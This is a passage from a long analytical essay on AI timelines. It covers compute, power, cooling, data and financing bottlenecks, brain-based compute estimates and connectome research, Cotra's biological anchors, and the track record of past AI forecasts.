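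Logic chips may be the next bottleneck, because newer AI chips use the same 3-nanometre process as the chips in the best phones. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports that TSMC kept its plan to invest $60–64 billion in 2026 and had about 25 construction projects under way. The extra 3-nanometre factory it announced in October will not reach volume production until 2028. TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said customers kept raising their orders and he couldn't tell whether the gap between demand and supply would widen or narrow.

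Even so, there will almost certainly be enough chips for the training run Epoch AI projected for 2030. The run would need nearly 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly 13 million of them that year. The total computing power of new chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so 2026 should add around 33 million. If annual sales then stayed at that level, the total would still pass 100 million in 2028.

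Keeping up *fivefold* growth is much harder. If new chip capacity grows only 2.5-fold a year, something else must supply the remaining factor of two. Part of it has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI found that their length has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year. The remaining factor of about 1.4 (2.5 × 1.4 × 1.4 is 4.9) presumably came from leading developers taking a larger share of the world's chips and using each chip more efficiently.

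AI labs can't indefinitely increase their training compute by running for longer, using shorter numbers or taking a larger share of the world's chips. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, since better chips and methods arrive in the meantime, and on current trends the longest runs will reach that length around 2027. Chips have also become faster by using numbers of 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, but there is little or no room to go further, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The leading labs' share of chips has more room to grow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute kept growing a third faster than the industry's, they would use about 80% within five years. After that, their compute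 could grow only as fast as the world's.

### Electricity and the grid

The largest AI sites now draw around a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and the power draw of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, one site would reach 5 GW in late 2028. Epoch AI gave 5 GW as the top of its range for 2030.

Construction plans suggest that computing power at the largest sites will grow somewhat more slowly. The record for a single site doubled every seven months up to June 2026, according to Epoch AI. The largest planned site in its database, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. Compared with Colossus 2 today, that implies a doubling every ten or eleven months. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so any larger one due by early 2028 would already be under construction. Epoch AI's database covers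 only 44% of the world's AI compute and might have missed one, although a site that big is hard to hide.

However, construction has gone faster than expected before. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that bigger data centers would take longer to build, citing Hyperion, which was expected to be completed in late 2029 or 2030. Much of Hyperion now looks likely to open about two years earlier.

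The world as a whole has enough electricity. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* describes an International Energy Agency scenario in which data centers use 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, about half of it for AI. The difficulty is getting several gigawatts to one place on time. A developer who wants grid power joins a queue of large projects applying to a utility, which studies whether its lines can carry the load and may have to build a substation first. Few companies make the large transformers that substations need or the turbines that new gas plants need, and by 2025 buyers often had to wait several years for either. Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity?* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on the danger of having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in".

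Developers can avoid much of the queue for grid connections by using power generated at or next to their sites. xAI installed gas turbines beside its first Memphis data center, and Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania campus. Two utilities objected that Amazon would avoid paying its share of grid costs. Gas plants also need pipelines, which can take as long to approve as power lines.

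Expensive power is still worth buying. The 107-day run above would use about 1.9 billion kilowatt-hours, which costs roughly $115 million at 6 cents each. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, a 750-megawatt site would cost $37.5 billion, or about $2.2 billion for 107 days of use if it lasts five years. Electricity is only about 5% of the total. A company could pay double for it without much effect on its budget, and would lose far more by leaving finished chips idle for a few months.

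Companies can also spread one training run over several sites. Epoch AI has described how a 10 GW run could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. In a study with the power industry's research institute EPRI, Epoch AI projected that the largest runs of 2030 would draw 4–16 GW. Difficulty getting power will probably delay individual sites by months or years, but companies that plan early and pay high prices can get enough for runs of that size.

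### Cooling

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. A 1 GW data center therefore produces almost 1 GW of heat, and its operator has to move that heat outdoors as fast as the chips produce it. The equation is:

Heat = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy it takes to warm one kilogram of a substance by one degree Celsius, about 4,200 joules for water. If water leaves the servers 10 degrees warmer than it arrived, each kilogram carries away 42,000 joules. Removing 1 GW of heat, or a billion joules a second, then takes about 24 tonnes of water a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. The water recirculates, so the site doesn't consume 24 tonnes a second. A rise of 20 degrees would halve the flow.

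Water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same rise in temperature. This mattered little when a rack, a cabinet full of servers, drew 10 or 20 kilowatts. Nvidia now sells racks of 72 Blackwell chips that draw about 120 kilowatts. If the air warmed by 10 degrees as it passed through, cooling one of these racks would take ten cubic metres of air a second, blowing at more than 25 kilometres an hour. Water warmed by the same amount does the job with three litres a second. Stronger fans are a poor solution because their power use rises with roughly the cube of the airflow, so doubling the flow takes about eight times the power. Designers could spread the chips out, but the chips exchange data constantly, and short cables are faster and cheaper.

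Most large new AI sites use direct liquid cooling. A metal plate with fine channels sits on each chip, and treated water flows through the channels and picks up heat. The water passes through a heat exchanger, which transfers the heat to a second loop that runs outdoors. Separate loops keep dirt out of the channels. Fans usually still cool some other parts, such as power supplies.

Immersion cooling submerges whole servers in a liquid that does not conduct electricity. In the simpler version, pumps circulate the liquid. In the other, the liquid boils on the chips, and the vapour condenses on a cold coil above and drips back. Boiling absorbs a lot of heat, but technicians have to lift wet servers out of the tank for repairs, and some of the fluids are long-lasting pollutants that manufacturers have started to abandon.

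To release heat outdoors, operators have to trade water use against electricity use. A cooling tower evaporates some of the water it cools. Each kilogram that evaporates removes about 2.4 million joules, so removing 1 GW of heat this way takes around 0.4 tonnes of water a second, or 36,000 tonnes a day, which is about as much as 120,000 Americans use at home. A dry cooler blows air over sealed pipes, like a car radiator. It evaporates no water, but its fans use more electricity, and it can't cool anything below the temperature of the air. If the chips need colder water than that, the operator has to run refrigeration machines. Direct liquid cooling makes the choice easier because it can work with water at 40°C or more, and the air outside is nearly always cooler than that.

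Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total power a site uses divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis used 1.2 for AI data centers and 1.5 for others. A 1 GW site has 833 MW for computing at a PUE of 1.2 and 667 MW at 1.5. PUE doesn't measure water use. It also counts fans inside the servers as computing equipment, so a company that replaces them with liquid cooling can save electricity without improving its PUE.

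Cooling adds cost and delay, but it doesn't cap the growth of AI. Eliminating all the overhead at a site with a PUE of 1.2 would allow 20% more computing, which is less than three months' growth in chip capacity at the present rate. Engineers have also handled comparable amounts of heat for decades. A nuclear reactor that generates 1 GW of electricity gives off about 2 GW of waste heat. The delays come from local problems. An older hall designed for air cooling needs new pipes and pumps before it can take the latest racks, and a town short of water may refuse a permit for cooling towers, forcing the company to pay for dry coolers. Cooling would look more like a real cap if many sites had power and chips but couldn't run the chips without overheating.

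### How much text is left

The usual scaling rule is to increase training data and model size in proportion. Compute grows with the product of the two, so a hundredfold increase in compute requires about ten times as much data. In 2024 the largest known training sets held around 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion, excluding duplicates. Training on all of it would use 30 times as much data and allow models 30 times as large, which would take about 900 times as much compute, or 8 × 10^28 FLOP.

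The 2030 run is two and a half times as large as that, so it would need about 800 trillion tokens, more than all the text on the indexed web. Developers can train on the same text several times, though each repetition helps less. They can also use images and video, which Epoch AI guessed could add some 400 trillion tokens, counting each image or second of video as 22 tokens. Nobody knows how much training on video would improve a model's performance on text tasks such as writing a contract.

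These figures seem to conflict with LeCun's remark that 20 to 30 trillion tokens are nearly all the public text on the internet. Quality explains much of the difference. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds roughly 100 trillion tokens, but filtering for one well-known training set removed about 85% of the collected text. The same filter would leave about 15 trillion tokens of Common Crawl. If developers can't use the rest, they have already used most of the good text.

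Developers can get around the shortage of data by having AI produce it, which works best when checking an answer is easier than finding one. A model can write a thousand solutions to a programming problem, and developers can test them all automatically and train the next model on those that pass. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned entirely from games against itself. Reinforcement learning needs even less text, but somebody has to supply suitable tasks and reliable grading, which are much easier to produce for mathematics than for management.

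*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, warns that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities a model already gained from text. If so, running out of text would eventually slow both pretraining and reinforcement learning. No such slowdown is visible yet. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before, and reinforcement learning has greatly improved results on tasks whose answers can be checked. A shortage of data is likely to slow progress on open-ended work first.

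### Who pays for it

Worldwide investment in AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies would increasingly have to fund further growth from savings or outside money.

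Lenders have so far been willing to fund AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, which the company announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps supply the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected part, which is also repaid last, pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the next year or two, but with these guarantees, a fall in AI revenue would hit suppliers with losses just as their sales fell.

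SK hynix expects the big cloud companies to increase their investment by more than 60% in 2027. AI chips have improved by about 49% a year in performance per dollar, so 60% more money buys about 2.4 times as much new compute. That roughly matches the present growth of 2.5-fold a year. If leading developers could no longer increase their share of compute, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year to sustain fourfold growth. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, around a sixth of the world's present output. Nobody would invest that much unless AI was already making the economy grow much faster.

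Rising demand for AI helps pay for chips, but serving users also takes chips that could be used for training. Epoch AI found that AI's power use was split about equally between training, experiments and running models for users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) found that users' demand for tokens was growing much faster than the supply. The price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% that year.

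Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, though the rate varies enormously between benchmarks. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost less than $8 in a year and about 60 cents in two. Better chips explain only a small part of the fall, and most of the rest comes from smaller models and better software. The fall matters for forecasts that include a price limit, such as the LEAP panel's, which is five times the cost of human labor. A system that had all the required abilities but cost 100 times as much as human labor would come under that limit about 14 months later. A shortage of compute would therefore delay the first system with a new ability more than it would delay the cheaper systems that later match it.

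### What slower growth would do to forecasts

How much a slowdown matters depends on how much more compute human-level AI requires, which nobody knows. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year until the end of 2028. It could then continue at that rate, slow to the 2.5-fold growth of chip capacity, or slow to 1.5-fold, about what better chips alone would provide if spending stayed flat. Ignoring improvements in software, these are the dates at which compute would reach various multiples of its level at the end of 2026:

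| Compute needed | Fivefold throughout | 2.5-fold after 2028 | 1.5-fold after 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | mid-2028 | mid-2028 | mid-2028 |
| 1,000 times | spring 2031 | early 2033 | early 2038 |
| 100,000 times | early 2034 | early 2038 | mid-2049 |

The slowdown would mostly come too late to affect forecasts of human-level AI in 2027 or 2028. It would delay later forecasts, perhaps by decades for those who think AI needs far more compute. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that pace, progress equal to that of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release could take another 20 to 25 years.

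That estimate assumes compute remains the main source of progress. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, since companies would keep adding chips, chips would keep improving, and researchers could still train new models on a fixed supply of chips. Better software would make every date in the table earlier, especially if AI does much of the research, although researchers also need compute to test their ideas.

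Sarma and colleagues report that models based on compute trends give central estimates for AGI in the 2030s. A slowdown in compute growth would affect these forecasts the most, because much of the growth they rely on would have to happen after the present sources of extra compute run out.

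## Whether human-level AI requires understanding the brain

Forecasts based on compute need an estimate of how much compute human-level AI requires, and forecasters have often taken theirs from the human brain. Other people think the brain is a reason to expect a long wait. Their argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is the only known system with human-level general intelligence.
2. Nobody understands how the brain produces that intelligence.
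3. People cannot build what they do not understand.

The first two claims are reasonable. The conclusion that human-level AI must wait for a much better theory of the brain depends on the third, which has good counterexamples.

### Building without understanding

Evolution produced human brains by variation and selection, which require no understanding of how brains work. A blind search can evidently succeed, then, but it may be slow, since evolution took more than 500 million years and an enormous number of animals.

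The Wright brothers flew in 1903 with fixed wings and propellers, before biologists could fully explain how birds fly. They had built a wind tunnel, measured the lift of about 200 model wings and used the results to design their aircraft. Engineers can therefore match an animal's ability without copying or understanding the animal, though whether they can do so without understanding their own machine is a separate question.

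Deep learning is a better counterexample, because its developers write the training procedure but can't explain most of what the billions of numbers in a trained model do. Even so, AI proved major theorems in 2026. Training, like evolution, searches for whatever works. But it calculates which small changes will reduce the error instead of relying on random mutations, so it takes months instead of millions of years. Anyone who holds the third premise has to argue that this kind of search can't find the abilities AI still lacks.

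The best reply is the weaker claim that without a theory of intelligence, nobody can tell which missing parts matter or how far away they are. The Wrights could calculate how much lift and engine power their aircraft needed, but AI developers can't calculate what kind of memory or learning a system needs to run an office for a year. LeCun thinks the essential missing part is a model of the physical world, and Chollet has stressed efficient learning, but there is no accepted theory for judging whether either is right.

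This reply is correct, but it justifies a wide range of dates. People who can't tell how far away human-level AI is can't know that it is distant, and they can't be nearly certain that it will arrive in 2027. Scott Alexander's February 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, criticizes readers who treat the flaws in a forecast as permission to assume that nothing unusual will happen.

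### What neuroscientists have mapped

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons by the usual count. In 1986, after 15 years of work, biologists published its connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that connect them. Nobody has yet used that map to build a complete working simulation of the worm (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*). OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but it can't yet make the worm follow a chemical trail, find its preferred temperature or learn, as real worms do. A newer model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the worm's zigzag movement and some basic sensing, but *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes it as a model of one kind of behaviour, not of the whole nervous system.

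Maps of larger brains are recent, and those of mammals cover only tiny samples:

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped so far |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | Whole nervous system (1986) |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 in one female's brain | Whole brain (2024); a male's brain and nerve cord (2026) |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons (2025) |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, with about 16,000 neurons (2024) |

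The mouse sample is about 0.2% of the brain and contains 523 million synapses. Software traced most of its neurons, but people have checked only a small fraction of the tracing. In the human sample, people have fully checked 104 neurons.

The map of the male fly's neurons, released in September 2026, is the largest so far, with more than 166,000 neurons. Januszewski and Jain (2026) write in *A connectomics milestone* that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach".

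Money is part of the reason. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm and roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on fish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a price of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion, less than a tenth of what the world now invests in AI chips and data centers each year. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so the field could grow a great deal with more funding.

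### Why a wiring diagram is not a working model

Even a perfect connectome leaves out much of what a simulation needs. It shows how many synapses connect two neurons, but Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that it doesn't give the strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal arrives or the electrical properties of each neuron. Suppose neuron A has ten synapses onto a third neuron and neuron B has five. The connectome makes A look twice as influential, but if B's synapses are three times as strong, B has more influence.

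Neurons also communicate outside the mapped connections. When researchers stimulated neurons in living worms and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons, signals often spread differently from what the wiring predicted. This is partly because neurons release chemicals that reach other cells without passing through a synapse.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, measured how much the wiring can do by itself. They turned a fly connectome into an untrained network of 172,433 very simple simulated neurons and connected it to a simulated body through two fixed rules. The virtual fly had to walk around obstacles to sources of odour, and it reached 95% of them. When the researchers shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs, it reached only 18%, so the specific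 wiring matters.

The failures in the same study show what the map lacks. Only seven of 15 pathways with known functions behaved correctly in the model. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not activate its target muscle's motor neuron until the researchers added, by hand, an electrical connection that exists in real flies but is missing from the map. An odour activated 68% of the cells in the model's smell-memory centre, compared with 5–10% in a living fly. To correct this, the researchers cut the output of one class of neuron to 15% of what the map implied. One important neuron inhibits its neighbours in a real fly but excited them in the model, because software had misidentified the chemical it releases.

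Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain model is faithful. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and three co-authors connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The fly walked realistically even though worms have no legs, so the trained network had evidently learned whatever the worm's wiring couldn't supply.

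*How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in untrained networks. Many networks with scrambled wiring produced a stronger walking rhythm than the real wiring. The real wiring was better only at making opposing muscles take turns. On a scale where 1 is perfect alternation, one real connectome scored 0.31 and none of its scrambled versions exceeded 0.15. A convincing test must therefore compare the real wiring with a scrambled version, as Minnick and colleagues also did.

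The best-known demonstration of 2026 did not pass such a test. In March, the chief executive of the startup Eon Systems announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly," and a video of the virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding went viral. According to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, the brain model only chose among commands such as "go forward" and "groom", and separate controllers with walking and grooming already built in carried them out. A script of a few rules could have produced much the same video. Eon's technical account was more careful than its announcement.

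A working copy of a human brain is therefore a long way off. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts that the first emulations of flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, but that emulating mice and humans would take enormous investment. If copying the brain were the only way to build human-level AI, forecasts that it will arrive in the next few years would be unrealistic.

AI companies aren't trying to copy the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which produces the same behaviour as a brain by the same internal causes, from a simulation, which only has to match the behaviour. HLMI and the other milestones require even less, because a machine can do a job in its own way. AI may also help us understand the brain, since it has already made brain mapping much cheaper by tracing neurons automatically. Human-level AI could therefore arrive before we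 understand the brain and then help explain it.

### The brain as a yardstick

People can use the brain to estimate how much compute intelligence needs without knowing how the brain works. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) judged that the most informative method was to count what the brain's parts do. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each carries a signal once every one to ten seconds. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

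Physics puts a rough upper limit on how much computation the brain can do. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations per second than that. Carlsmith also considered estimates scaled up from the retina and visual cortex, but gave them less weight because nobody is sure what those regions do or how typical they are.

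Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. One Blackwell chip does about 1.8 × 10^15 useful operations a second, so a single chip may already have the brain's processing power. Carlsmith stresses that his estimate assumes the right software, which may be very hard to create, and enough memory to run it. Less processing power might also be enough, since the most efficient way to do a task may be nothing like the brain's.

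Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP per second a brain does about 10^24 FLOP by the age of 30. Epoch AI's estimates put training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. The comparison depends on which estimate of the brain is right:

| Brain's FLOP per second | FLOP in 30 years | GPT-4's training | Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 2,000 times as much | 50,000 times as much |
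| 10^15 | 10^24 | 20 times as much | 500 times as much |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | One fifth | 5 times as much |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 1/50,000 | 1/2,000 |

Unless the brain does far more computation than Carlsmith thinks likely, developers have already used more than a person's brain does while growing up, without producing human-level AI. So a lifetime's worth of compute isn't enough with the methods they used. The brain may have a better way of learning. Evolution also shaped it before birth, whereas a model starts from random numbers. The table can't show which explanation matters more, or whether more compute or better software would solve the problem.

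### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra turned the yardstick into a forecast in 2020, long before she joined METR. She wanted to know when companies could afford to train "transformative AI", which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains for general readers, had roughly four steps:

1. Estimate how much compute the brain uses, and from that how much a comparable AI system would need to run.
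2. Estimate how much compute developers would need to *train* that system with the methods of 2020.
3. Forecast how quickly better algorithms will reduce this requirement, how quickly compute will get cheaper, and how much companies will spend.
4. Find the year in which a company can afford the training run.

The second step is the hardest, so Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors, and took a weighted average. The lowest was the computation in one human lifetime. The highest, more than 10^40 FLOP, was the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals in evolutionary history. The estimates between them were for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain, and they depend on how long the system must work before it gets feedback on whether it has succeeded. If the system runs at 10^15 FLOP per second and training takes 10^12 attempts, one-second attempts require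 10^27 FLOP. One-hour attempts require 3,600 times as much.

Cotra's median forecast was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 post, the main error was in the forecast of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make compute about 30% more effective each year, but the real figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress on general ability, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 model had become easy. Cotra had warned that she'd spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model.

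Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold that Cotra's model implied. If transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, reaching it takes almost 22 years at the slower rate and under 12 at the faster one. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which gave a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's newer growth figures into Davidson's version, the date moved to 2030. Astral Codex Ten counts this as a success for the method, since one or two corrections brought the forecast into line with current opinion. But current opinion could be wrong, and we will only know whether the corrected date is right when human-level AI arrives or is long delayed.

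Critics attacked different parts of the model:

- **The anchors.** Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, didn't trust them. He also expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. No such break with deep learning has occurred, but he was right that Cotra's date was probably too late.
- **The growth assumptions.** Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and noticed how little evidence supported the forecast of algorithmic progress.
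- **The narrow range.** Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used single numbers where she should have used ranges. This made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.
- **The missing environment.** Commenters on *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* discussed the cost of simulating a world for the evolving animals to live in, which may fall more slowly than the cost of training a network.

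The most basic objection comes from Sarma and colleagues, who point out that the model assumes brain-like amounts of compute will produce AGI, which nobody has demonstrated. They also warn that modest changes to the estimate for the brain can move the forecast by decades. The size of the shift depends on how fast effective compute grows. At 10.7-fold a year, a tenfold error moves the date by only about a year, so Carlsmith's whole range from 10^13 to 10^17 spans about four years. If growth slowed to twofold a year, the same range would span 13 years. Uncertainty about the brain's compute therefore matters much more to forecasters who expect compute growth to slow soon.

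### Energy and experience

A human brain uses about 20 watts, or about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years. A training run ten times the size of Grok 4's would use about 1.9 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly 360,000 times as much. The brain is far more efficient, but AI's disadvantage is smaller than it looks, because developers train a model once and can then copy it. Spread over a million copies, the training energy comes to 1,900 kilowatt-hours each, less than a brain uses in 30 years.

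The energy needed to run each copy matters more for forecasts that include a price limit. A Blackwell chip and its share of the site's equipment draw about 2,500 watts, the same as 125 brains. At Huang's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, an hour on that chip costs about $3, including electricity. The LEAP definition of AGI allows a system to cost five times as much as human labor, so a system replacing a worker who costs $40 an hour could run about 65 chips at once and stay within the limit. The brain's efficiency would delay AGI, under this definition, only if the system needed more chips than that.

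Models learn from far more language than people do, which is a better reason to expect delays. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 30 years. By 2024, leading models had trained on about 15 trillion tokens, some 50,000 times as much. This comparison overstates the gap, since people also learn from sight and touch, and evolution gave them some abilities that models have to learn in training. Even so, the gap is almost certainly large.

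Inefficient learning matters little where an AI can practice extensively. Carlsmith mentions that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, trained on about 4.9 million games against itself. A professional who played ten games a day for 20 years would play only 73,000, yet the program became far stronger than any human player. But developers can't generate thousands of realistic ten-year careers in management, or let an AI ruin thousands of real companies while it learns. For jobs like these, human-level AI may have to wait for more efficient learning, or for general skills that carry over from work that is easier to practice.

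The brain proves that much more efficient learning than current AI systems achieve is physically possible. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information, far too little to specify every synapse, so evolution must have supplied rules for growing and training a brain instead of a finished one. Those rules might be fairly compact, which makes it more plausible that human or automated researchers could discover something equivalent, though nobody knows how long that would take.

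## How past forecasts have fared

AI researchers have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s. The best-known early forecasts were far too optimistic, but recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious.

### Simon, Minsky and the 1960s

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date this to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original sources of many early forecasts, dates it to 1960. The bibliography in *Herbert Simon, 1916--2001* treats the 1965 book and an earlier one as the same work, which probably explains the two dates. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and machines could not do all human work by either date.

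Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate how bold Simon was, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. But the forecast was still wrong, because although Simon expected people to have jobs in 1980, he also expected machines to be technically able to do those jobs, and they weren't. He could expect both because people can have a comparative advantage even if machines are better at everything, just as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him.

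Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, or by the mid-1990s. A more extreme prediction attributed to him is less reliable. Darrach (1970) reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying this. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described the robot Shakey as almost ready to explore the moon, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

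In 1959, I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a central date of 1979 and a range of 1972 to 1989. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years, which put his central date 15 years later than in his 1959 forecast.

Many of their colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and the largest group, 42%, correctly expected them to take more than 50 years. Famous predictions like Simon's therefore don't represent the whole field at the time.

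### Armstrong and Sotala's study

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to assess whether anyone had made these forecasts well. Two researchers working for the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with AI risk, had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the year by which the forecaster gave even odds of human-level AI if there was one, the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the median answer if the source was a survey. A poll of dozens of scientists therefore counted the same as one journalist's remark.

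The 95 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analysed often differed by 50 years or more, but many put human-level AI about two decades away. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A date 20 years away suits forecasters because it makes their work seem important but is unlikely to be proved wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala considered the clustering only weak evidence that forecasters choose dates this way. They found little support for another theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

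The study also mistakenly concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced the mistake to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert. Good, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and three others appeared in both groups, so the study was partly comparing people with themselves. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* and pointed out that publishing the data had made it possible.

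Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what the forecasters actually did:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

In a cleaned version of the data, AI Impacts (2015) found that the median date predicted in statements since 2000 was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. The groups are small, but they clearly differ. A gap of similar size separates AI safety leaders from the expert panel today.

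The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one version of it came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Public statements also tend to give dates about ten years earlier than surveys of similar people, presumably because people with surprising views are more eager to publish them. The cluster at 20 years may therefore reflect the habits of a few groups.

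A forecast that human-level AI is twenty years away may not always be mistaken. It was wrong in 1965, but a forecaster who made it in 2012 was predicting 2032, which is close to the current Metaculus median.

### Forecasts for 2025

According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), academics became averse to speculation after the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for overpromising. This caution may have made researchers' survey forecasts too conservative once progress became fast.

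The website AI Digest set up a cleaner test. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, it asked 421 people to forecast several measures of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI helped score the results:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
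| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
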